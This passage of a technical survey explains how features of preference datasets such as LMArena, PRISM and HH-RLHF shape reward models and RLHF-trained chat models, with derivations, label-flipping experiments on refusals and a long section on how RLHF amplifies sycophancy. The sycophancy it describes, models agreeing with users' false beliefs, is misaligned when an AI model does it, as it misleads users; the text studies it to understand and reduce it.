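| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14); no usable harmful advice (+14); direct advice in place of a clarifying question (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14); expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer in place of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44); addressing abortion with substance (+11) | Answering only "yes" (−32); declining to give an opinion on a controversy (−14); asserting a definite opinion (−8) |
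| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36); traditional, cautious choices (+17) | Prose in place of lists (−48); stressing sustainability (−34); cultural or spiritual reflection (−25) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31); long explanation or personal anecdote (+29) | Brief reply without substance (−12); detailed reply of several sentences (−10) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34); advice on getting away with wrongdoing (−30) |
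| Tülu 3 | Fluent, coherent language (+43); answering the prompt directly (+41) | Short, minimal answer (−34); remarks about being an AI (−20); serious tone without humour (−12) |

In the Reddit row, voters apparently liked long explanations but disliked detailed ones, so the two features must differ in some way that their descriptions miss. Movva and colleagues say that a description is only a starting point for reading the pairs.

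Across the datasets, annotators generally preferred answers that address the question and answers with visible structure, but many other preferences varied by dataset. To compare the datasets directly, the team used GPT-5 mini to check for the same twelve features in up to 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Preferences in LMArena and Reddit were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. A flippant joke helped an answer in LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped a good deal in LMArena but was the most disliked of the compared features in PRISM. Reddit annotators favored a critical stance that stresses bad consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disfavored it.

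The joking answer about hot dogs would probably win on LMArena but lose in PRISM. Training mixtures often pool the two datasets, which gives the model contradictory evidence about jokes. Whether it learns to favor them may depend almost entirely on how many pairs each dataset contributes.

The most consequential conflict between the datasets is over refusals. In LMArena, answers that refuse have a win rate 31 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refused requests were mostly for sexual or otherwise toxic material, and that voters had nearly always picked the model that complied. HH-RLHF annotators tended to prefer refusals when requests were violent or illegal. The difference comes partly from the task, because Anthropic's crowdworkers chose answers under instructions about helpfulness and harm, whereas LMArena visitors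 wanted their own requests fulfilled.

PRISM's participants also disliked refusals, but these were mostly refusals to discuss abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method, a regression of participants' scores on surface features of the answers. Refusals lowered scores most clearly, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them less. Together, the surface features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

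### Predicting a choice without causing it

The table shows which features the regression associates with winning, but not why annotators chose as they did. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that stress sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. The pairs suggest that these answers lost because they raised sustainability when users had asked for something else. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for environmental reasons. Another wanted to build a first website and got advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

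These annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. The request for diverse values may have caused the problem, since it pushes a model to mention the environment when nobody asked about it. In a conversation about restaurants in Barcelona, where ingredients are relevant, one annotator gave locally sourced and sustainable food as a reason for choosing an answer. But irrelevance may not be the whole explanation, because the size of the effect also varied with annotators' politics and country.

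The annotators' reasons hardly matter for training. A reward model trained on comparisons in which answers about sustainability lose may score such answers lower even when the user has asked about sustainability. Similarly, annotators may have penalized uncertainty in HH-RLHF only because they wanted an answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their choices never to sound unsure.

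We can more safely infer that list formatting itself influenced annotators' choices, because some of them said they chose an answer for its list format. To test whether any feature has this effect, researchers would have to show people two answers that differ only in that feature, and the ordinary data contains very few such pairs.

### Reversing the labels on refusals

Changing the labels can show what a reward model learns from them. Movva and colleagues ranked LMArena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, so that the refusal became the chosen response. They then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the best of several answers highest.

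The reward model trained on the original LMArena votes was right on 8.9% of the safety questions. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model systematically preferred the unsafe answer. Accuracy rose as the team reversed more labels, reaching 46.2% at 1,000 reversals. Scores on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The votes came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small fraction of the labels caused much of the problem.

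This is much stronger evidence than the regressions, because the prompts and answers stayed the same and only the labels on selected pairs changed. The gain is unlikely to come from disturbing labels in general, since Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of labels at random and saw fairly small losses in accuracy. But the repaired reward model, at 46.2% accuracy, is still wrong more than half the time. Nobody trained a chat model against it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a model would refuse, or whether it would start refusing harmless requests too.

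The same 1,000 labels also affect LMArena's public ranking of models. When the team reversed those votes and recomputed the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A developer who tunes a model to climb the original ranking is under some pressure to make it refuse less.

### Starting from principles or named traits

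Two other methods describe preferences in words from the start. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a model labels answers accordingly. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles to explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how often each principle predicts the annotator's choice, and retains the best few.

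The researchers tested the resulting list by checking whether a model that reads it can reproduce labels it hasn't seen. In the most informative test, they reversed all the labels in a set of human comparisons, so that the worse answer counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of these labels when given no principles, and with 66% when given principles drawn from 65 reversed pairs. The list evidently captured something about the labels that the model would not have applied by default. It is still a lossy summary, and a different list might do equally well.

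Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 from the earlier method. The earlier method also missed the preference for formatting and unsafe answers in LMArena. Although they were testing a competitor to their own method, they found that it did as well as theirs on PKU-SafeRLHF, and better when a single regression included both sets of features.

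Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, went back to naming traits in advance. For each trait on a list drawn from earlier research and online discussion, a Gemini model says which answer in a pair shows more of it, and the toolkit compares those verdicts with the human labels. The measure is called strength:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

A trait's strength is its relevance multiplied by Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$. Relevance is the share of pairs that differ on the trait. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and in the version used here it equals $2b-1$, where $b$ is the label balance. In the hot dog table, praise has a label balance of 75%, so its kappa is 0.5. Eight out of ten pairs differ in praise, so its strength is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Strength shrinks when a trait is rare, unlike a change in win rate.

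Refusals usually lose on LMArena, but they are uncommon, which explains an apparent disagreement between the two studies. On 10,000 LMArena conversations, Findeis and colleagues gave refusing a strength of only −0.05, while Movva and colleagues found a loss of 31 points. The refusal feature was active in just 16% of Movva and colleagues' pairs, and $-0.31 \times 0.16$ is about −0.05. The samples and adjustments differ, so the exact match is partly luck.

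The traits with the highest strength on LMArena were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and giving examples and sounding confident (0.10 each). Conciseness, an avoidant tone and admitting limitations scored below zero. Strength doesn't control for length, so formatting and examples may score high partly because answers that use them are longer. PRISM's participants also preferred confident, correct and longer answers, but wanted them more polite and less casual. They marked down definite opinions on contested questions, so confidence here cannot mean taking sides. Findeis and colleagues say that "encouraged" in their results means only a correlation, and that annotators may never have intended to encourage the trait.

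The most useful comparison is between different labellers judging the same answers. In the MultiPref dataset, each of 10,000 pairs has five labels: two from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Each person labelled only some of the pairs. The preference for verbosity had a strength of about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for the model. The preference for formatting was also weakest among experts and strongest for the model. The three groups almost always favoured the same traits, but differed in how consistently they did so. Replacing people with a model judge would therefore leave the favoured traits much the same and make the preference for them somewhat stronger.

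The toolkit can also compare two models. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version competed on LMArena. On the same prompts, the LMArena version was more verbose than the public one (a strength of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95). LMArena's voters tend to reward length and formatting. Meta may have tuned the experimental version to suit them, but comparing outputs can't establish how either version was trained.

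### Whose taste the labels record

All these figures average over annotators. *PRISM-X* (2026) points out that few datasets hold enough information about individual annotators to analyze them separately. PRISM and Community Alignment are the main exceptions.

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to rank 21 models by how people scored them, and the ranking changed depending on which group did the scoring. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these moves are probably noise, because rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot. People in different places also ask about different things, which makes their scores harder to compare. But even when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked the same question, whether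 God exists, they differed over the answers.

No model suited most people. US participants picked the best-liked model at most 45% of the time when it was shown beside three others. In simulations, various groups chose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction in the US sample was, if anything, higher than when a representative group of 100 did, but participants who weren't white were worse off.

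Community Alignment has more labels per person, with a median of 67 comparisons, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each preference varies between individuals. Annotators disagreed most about the use of prose instead of lists, which was also the feature they disliked most overall. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn to use lists, even though nearly one in five users would prefer prose if users resemble the annotators. Adjusting this one preference for each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by about one percentage point of AUC.

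Tastes also varied with background. The effects of spiritual reflection and sustainability differed most clearly by politics. Support for traditional choices that respect authority differed by country, and preferences between prose and lists differed by age, gender and education. These tests show that groups differ, but not why. Country is also a crude guide to a person's tastes. In the survey behind Community Alignment, which covered 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, Zhang and colleagues found substantial numbers of people with traditional tastes and with secular tastes in every country.

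Whether such differences reach a finished model depends on what the raters were judging. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. People who rated the same answer gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The team then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, starting from each of seven models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' data scored 4.7 points better on the same measure than those trained on Black raters' data,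 and models trained on women's data scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

The choice of raters can change a chat model's behaviour, at least on the quality being rated. The gaps between groups of raters are modest, and agreement within each group was low. How the developers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating, including contradictory ones, reduced toxicity by about 53% more than settling each case by majority vote first.

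It would be more surprising if raters' opinions reached a model through conversations unrelated to those opinions. Two researchers tested for this in a small, informal experiment with PRISM. They took about 600 preference pairs from each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations in which participants were not instructed to discuss values or controversies. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs with DPO and gave all four models questions from international opinion surveys. If the models had picked up national opinions, each model's answers should have resembled those of its own country more than those of the other three.

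The models showed no reliable advantage in matching their own country's opinions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the US and UK models had an advantage of about 0.02, the Chilean and Mexican models did slightly worse, and every margin of error included zero. Differences in style were faint at most. The US model used a few more colons and the UK model a few more question marks, but a classifier identified which of the two wrote an answer with only 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

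This null result is weak evidence, since 600 pairs and a model of half a billion parameters might not be enough to reveal a real effect. It also doesn't contradict Ali and colleagues, whose raters judged the same qualities that the team later measured, on prompts where those qualities varied. When two answers about a recipe contain no view on immigration, a rater's choice between them can reflect such a view only through a feature of style that happens to correlate with it. The researchers compared style only between the US and UK models, which wrote almost alike.

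## How an uneven label count becomes a trait

On LMArena, formatting has a label balance of about 60%, since formatted answers beat unformatted ones of similar length about that often. A model trained on those votes could format its answers slightly more often than before, 60% of the time, or nearly always. The earlier formulas for reward models and RLHF show which outcome to expect in an idealised case with a single feature.

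### The simplest case

Suppose that answers to the hot dog question differ only in whether they open with praise, and that the reward model gives every answer with praise a score of $w$ and every other answer a score of 0. If both answers in a pair contain praise, or neither does, their scores are equal whatever $w$ is, so the pair has no effect on $w$. If only one does, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a $\sigma(w)$ chance of winning. With praise on the chosen side in a share $p$ of these pairs (its label balance), the average loss over them is

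$$L(w) = -p \log \sigma(w) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(w) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = p$, which means

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fitted gap in score is zero at a label balance of 50%, 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%.

The ideal RLHF policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so every answer with praise gets the same factor, $e^{w/\beta}$, and every other answer gets a factor of 1. If a share $a$ of the reference model's answers contain praise, the new share $a'$ satisfies

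$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 20% of answers contain praise at the start, the odds are 0.25. At a label balance of 60% and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises the odds to 14.4 and the rate to 94%. At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is only 1.5, and the rate rises to 27%. The table gives the new rate for other values, starting from the same 20%.

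| Label balance | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 51% | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 70% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |

A label balance of 51% at $\beta = 0.1$ has the same effect as a balance of 60% at $\beta = 1$, and nobody would notice a 51% balance by reading the pairs. Only the ratio of score to $\beta$ matters, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. This makes it hard to compare $\beta$ values from papers that scale their scores differently.

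The new rate rarely equals the label balance. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the two match in general only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives both options equal probability. The new rate also depends on how often the reference model showed the feature. A feature that appears in 0.1% of the reference model's answers reaches only about 5% at a label balance of 60% and $\beta = 0.1$, and one that never appears stays at zero. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when this mismatch nearly eliminates an option that a minority of raters prefer.

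They looked for the conditions that produce it in Llama-2-7B by sampling two answers to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. They then replaced the KL penalty with one designed to make the model's choices match the reward model's. The mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B, so much of it remained. These figures concern individual answers, whereas a feature such as praise occurs in many answers and its overall share is usually less extreme.

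Matching the proportions of the labels is a reasonable aim for questions of taste, but it makes less sense when some of the labels are wrong. If 30% of raters chose a wrong answer, the model should not give that answer 30% of the time.

### Pooling datasets that disagree

Datasets can favour opposite things, as LMArena and PRISM do with jokes. Suppose a developer combines two datasets. The first has 30,000 pairs that differ in praise, with a label balance of 70% for praise, and the second has 10,000 such pairs, with a balance of 10%. Praise wins 21,000 pairs in the first and 1,000 in the second, which is 55% of the combined 40,000. If the model's starting rate of praise is 20%, the ideal rate at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 65%.

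This result is very sensitive to the mixture. With 15,000 pairs from the second dataset, the pooled balance is exactly 50% and the model's rate stays at 20%. With 20,000 pairs, the balance is 46% and the rate drops to about 5%. Developers who choose these proportions using skill benchmarks, as the Olmo 3 team mostly did, could change a trait a lot without noticing.

The calculation assumes that the reward model gives praise the same score for every prompt. If the reward model can tell from the prompts which dataset a pair resembles, it can fit a gap of +0.85 for one kind of prompt and −2.20 for the other. The ideal policy then praises 99.9% of the time on the first kind and almost never on the second, so the pooled figure of 65% doesn't match its behavior on either.

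*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that a dataset built from one fixed pair of models can look balanced overall even if a style marker, such as a heading, appears more often in chosen answers for mathematics and in rejected answers for chat. A model can still learn both habits because it can distinguish mathematics problems from chat. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, since the new pairs repeat the same contrast. Drawing answers from many models helps only if the models vary within each kind of task. Even then, some imbalance remains if better models tend to share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

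### A balanced feature that labels still favour

Length can hide a preference in a similar way. In each of the 500 invented pairs below, only one answer contains praise.

| Answer with praise is | Pairs | Wins for praise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the other | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| The same length | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Shorter than the other | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All pairs | 500 | 250 | 50% |

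When two answers are the same length, raters in this example choose the one with praise 60% of the time. But they also like long answers, and the answers with praise are more often the shorter ones, so praise looks perfectly balanced overall. A reward model that can measure both features fits this table exactly by giving praise a score of $\log 1.5 = 0.41$ and the longer answer an extra $\log 6 = 1.79$.

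Training on that reward makes the chat model write longer answers. It also multiplies the odds of praise among answers of any given length by 58 at $\beta = 0.1$. If 20% of the reference model's long answers contained praise, 94% of the trained model's long answers would. A developer who had checked only the bottom row of the table would have expected no change. Any other feature that varies with praise can hide a preference in the same way.

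### Why actual training gives different results

Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the ideal policy. How far a feature has moved by then depends on its label balance and also on the share $q$ of all pairs that differ in it. The feature's score initially grows at a rate proportional to $q(p - \tfrac12)$, which is half of what Findeis and colleagues call strength. Strength therefore indicates how fast a model starts to learn a preference, while label balance determines the preference it would have if training continued to the ideal policy.

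For example, suppose half of all pairs differ in formatting, with a balance of 60%, and 2% differ in sarcasm, with a balance of 90%. At first, the score for formatting grows about six times as fast as the score for sarcasm. But if training ran to completion, the gap for sarcasm would be five times as large. Stopping early therefore tends to favour common features over rare ones. It also limits the extreme rates in the first table, though Xiao and colleagues point out that the policy is still moving towards the same target.

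In a real network, the parameters that make "Great question!" more likely also affect other text, so a model might become warmer in general even if the labels favoured only that phrase.

Another complication is that when features occur together, a reward model can learn to reward any of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines four reward models trained on a dataset called Skywork. It measures how strongly certain features predicted human choices in 2,500 training examples, and compares this with the models' preferences on answers edited to isolate one feature. The results suggest that reward models often turn a modest association in the data into a stronger preference than people have. If so, the fitted gap would be larger than the log-odds formula gives. However, people may judge a feature differently once editing has made it stand out.

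DPO has the same ideal policy in theory, but because it trains on a fixed set of answers, it can fail to reach that policy for additional reasons.

### The general case, applied to sycophancy

Real reward models give different scores to different answers that share a feature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the effect of this variation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using agreement with a user's false belief as their main example. In the formulas below, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of this, so a larger $\beta$ in their paper means a weaker penalty and more movement away from the reference model.

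Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For any prompt, the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers from the reference model tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. RLHF then increases agreement, and if the covariance is negative, RLHF reduces it. Because $g$ is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

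$$\frac{a(1-a)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}$$

where $a$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The praise example is a special case with $a = 0.2$, $m_1 = 58$ and $m_0 = 1$. The formula gives an increase of about 0.74, which again takes 20% to 94%.

Shapira and colleagues note that $a(1-a)$ is close to zero when the reference model almost always gives the same kind of answer, which they say effectively prevents amplification. That holds for gentle training, but less well when $\beta$ is small. With the same $m_1$ and $m_0$, a model that agrees 1% of the time before training agrees 37% of the time afterward.

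When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is roughly $1 + r/\beta$, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. This mean-gap condition is easy to check, but it can predict the wrong direction when $\beta$ is smaller and the penalty is weaker. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so the condition predicts that agreement will rise. From a starting rate of 50%, agreement does rise to 55% at $\beta = 2$, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 15% because the few excellent corrections receive most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur, and many preference-training runs use a $\beta$ of about 0.1, where high scores matter a great deal.

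### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this best-of-$N$ method, the change in agreement is

$$N\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than the given answer. As $N$ grows, only answers with $U$ near 1 have much weight.

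Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. If 20% of answers contain praise and each of them outscores every plain answer, however slightly, best-of-4 selects praise whenever at least one of the four has it, which happens 59% of the time. Best-of-16 selects it 97% of the time. If nothing else affected the scores, a label balance of 51% would have the same effect as one of 90%. In practice, a larger advantage from another feature often outweighs a small one from praise.

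### From raters' choices to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the labels. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one on a given prompt, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these log-odds across the pairings. If one score per answer can explain the raters' choices exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the mean gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers. When every pairing has the same win rate $p$, it equals $\log(p/(1-p))$, the result derived above.

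When win rates differ, counting wins can mislead. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are pleasant and beat any correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are absurd and win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds is $0.8 \times 0.85 - 0.2 \times 3.89$, or about −0.10, so agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections. Label balance is a good guide to the reward when a feature has a similar effect in most pairs, and a worse one when the feature makes some answers very likely to lose.

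There may also be no single set of scores that fits human choices. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which preferences run in a circle: B usually beats D, D usually beats C, and C usually beats B. The average log-odds favours agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model slightly favours correction. They prove that this reversal cannot happen if the tilt towards agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's error. If all win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, the tilt must exceed 0.56 for the guarantee to hold. That corresponds to agreement winning about 64% of the time in every pairing, so the guarantee wouldn't apply if agreement won only 60% of the time.

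The tilt they describe favors the user's view, whatever it is. If half the users say a hot dog is a sandwich and half say it isn't, "yes" can have a label balance of 50% while "agrees with the user" has one of 60%. Balancing a dataset between two sides of an argument therefore doesn't stop a model from learning to agree with users on either side.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the tilt is larger when people label answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena all collect labels this way. Comparing the prompt writers' labels with other people's labels on the same prompts would test this conjecture.

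### A penalty for agreement

One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If praise is the unwanted feature, this gives $0.1 \times \log 58 = 0.41$, which exactly cancels the score gap that the labels created. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, so other preferences in the data keep their effect as far as possible.

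The penalty only holds agreement at its starting level, so a model that SFT has already made sycophantic stays sycophantic. The method also requires identifying which user beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. If an automatic detector does this, a model may learn to exploit its mistakes, perhaps by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper suggests a single average value. The team has not trained a model with its penalty, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward.

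### Reward models that prefer agreement

To see how common the problem is, the team took questions from existing factual tests and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other conversations, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

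On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so RLHF with these reward models could reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

The exact share is uncertain because the two instructions may also have changed the answers' tone, confidence or length. The team acknowledges this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also have no real error to correct, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

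The team next applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different model, without the special instructions. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and fell on the others. The theorem makes a pattern like this likely, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The test also shows that a tilt measured on artificial answers carries over to a model's ordinary ones. A public version of the second model, trained with PPO (the standard RLHF algorithm), was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF. The team did not train either version, so this difference can't be attributed to the reward models it scored.

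None of these experiments changed or counted labels, so they support only the step from reward to behaviour. The step from labels to reward still depends on theory.

### What a reward model learns from HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on that missing step. It compares two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets about summaries, web-based answers and following instructions, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo recorded which of 19 features each answer in the 160,800 pairs had, and a regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

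With HH-RLHF, harmless answers went from scoring 0.85 points lower than harmful ones to scoring 2.09 points higher, and the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal harmful one rose from 30% to 89%, while an eloquent answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal but less eloquent one fell from 80% to 69%.

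The direction fits the account well, since Anthropic built HH-RLHF partly to teach harmlessness. The size is harder to check because Revel and colleagues do not report how often harmless answers were chosen. Movva and colleagues found that avoiding usable harmful advice raised the win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points, which implies a score gap of only 0.28. But that feature is narrower than GPT-4 Turbo's overall judgment of harm, and the two regressions adjust for different variables, so the contrast is weak evidence of amplification.

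GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of pairs. If its judgments are right, only about 43,000 pairs could directly teach the reward model about the two qualities the dataset was built for. The labels on the rest may reflect differences in style or follow no pattern.

The reward model trained on HH-RLHF disagreed with 26% of the human labels. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, though some disagreement is unavoidable. If raters choose the answer with a certain feature in 60% of the pairs that differ in it, a reward model that perfectly fits that feature will score the rejected answer higher in the other 40%. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human label in only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with that label, compared with 86% where both agreed with it. Many of the disputed labels may be mistakes, but the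 models might also share a preference that the raters didn't have.

Changes in wording had a small effect on the reward model. When another model reworded 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% if the rewording made a chosen answer sound less positive.

### Whether chat models learn the differences in their data

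Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested how preference pairs change a chat model. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ on pairs of its own answers, which a reward model had labelled. GPT-4o mini then named the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected answers in 200 training pairs. It did the same for 200 pairs of the chat model's answers to new prompts, with one answer in each pair from before training and one from after.

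The two sets of differences were similar. Their KL divergence, which would be zero if the proportions were identical, was 0.21 for 11 features that the training was meant to improve, such as truthfulness, and 0.13 for 21 others, such as tone and humour. Huang and Goyal conclude that a model learns differences in proportion to their presence in the data. However, GPT-4o mini may often name the same few features for any two answers, which would make the sets look alike. A comparison with unrelated pairs would show how much of the similarity comes from GPT-4o mini. The log-odds formula predicts that strong training exaggerates differences, so exact proportionality would be slight evidence against the formula.

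A second comparison is more informative because it changes the labels while keeping the answers fixed. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered 60,000 prompts. In one dataset, a reward model picked the chosen answer, which came from Gemma about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's answer was always chosen, which tilts the labels more strongly toward any habit that Gemma has and Mistral lacks. A habit with a label balance of 79% when Gemma always wins, the same balance as praise in the earlier example of the two Qwen models, would have a balance of only about 62% if Gemma won 70% of the time for reasons unrelated to the habit.

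With the reward model's labels, 39.9% of the named differences in the training pairs were improvements in an intended feature, compared with 36.3% when Gemma's answer was always chosen. The gap was wider after training Llama-2-7B-Chat, when intended improvements made up 28.7% of the changes in its answers with the reward model's labels and 18.8% with Gemma's answer always chosen. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval was 10.4% before training, 11.5% after training with the reward model's labels, and 9.0% after training with Gemma's answer always chosen.

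Huang and Goyal also counted tokens. After training on the data in which Gemma always won, the model used more emojis and more of the symbols that make bold text and bullet points. Many of these tokens were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. The one "emoji" they name as more common in both the trained model's output and the chosen answers is actually the code for a line break, so the best-documented change is in layout.

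A similar effect appeared in mathematics. The chosen answers were human solutions to school problems, and the rejected ones were Llama-2-7B-Chat's own attempts, which contained fewer digits. After training, the model wrote more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

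## How chosen and rejected answers act differently in training

The log-odds formula describes where ideal training would take a feature. An actual DPO step works on two complete answers, pushing the probability of the chosen one up and the probability of the rejected one down. These two pushes can have quite different effects, and sometimes the chosen answer ends up less likely than it was before training.

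### The DPO gradient

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(\beta[s(y_r)-s(y_c)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta s(y_c)-\nabla_\theta s(y_r)\big]$$

The reference model is frozen, so $\nabla_\theta s(y)$ is just the gradient of the answer's log-probability under the model being trained. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the first term in the last brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, as an SFT step would, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the pair's weight. It starts at 0.5, when both shifts are zero, shrinks towards 0 as the model separates the answers correctly, and grows towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way. The factor $\beta$ scales the whole step.

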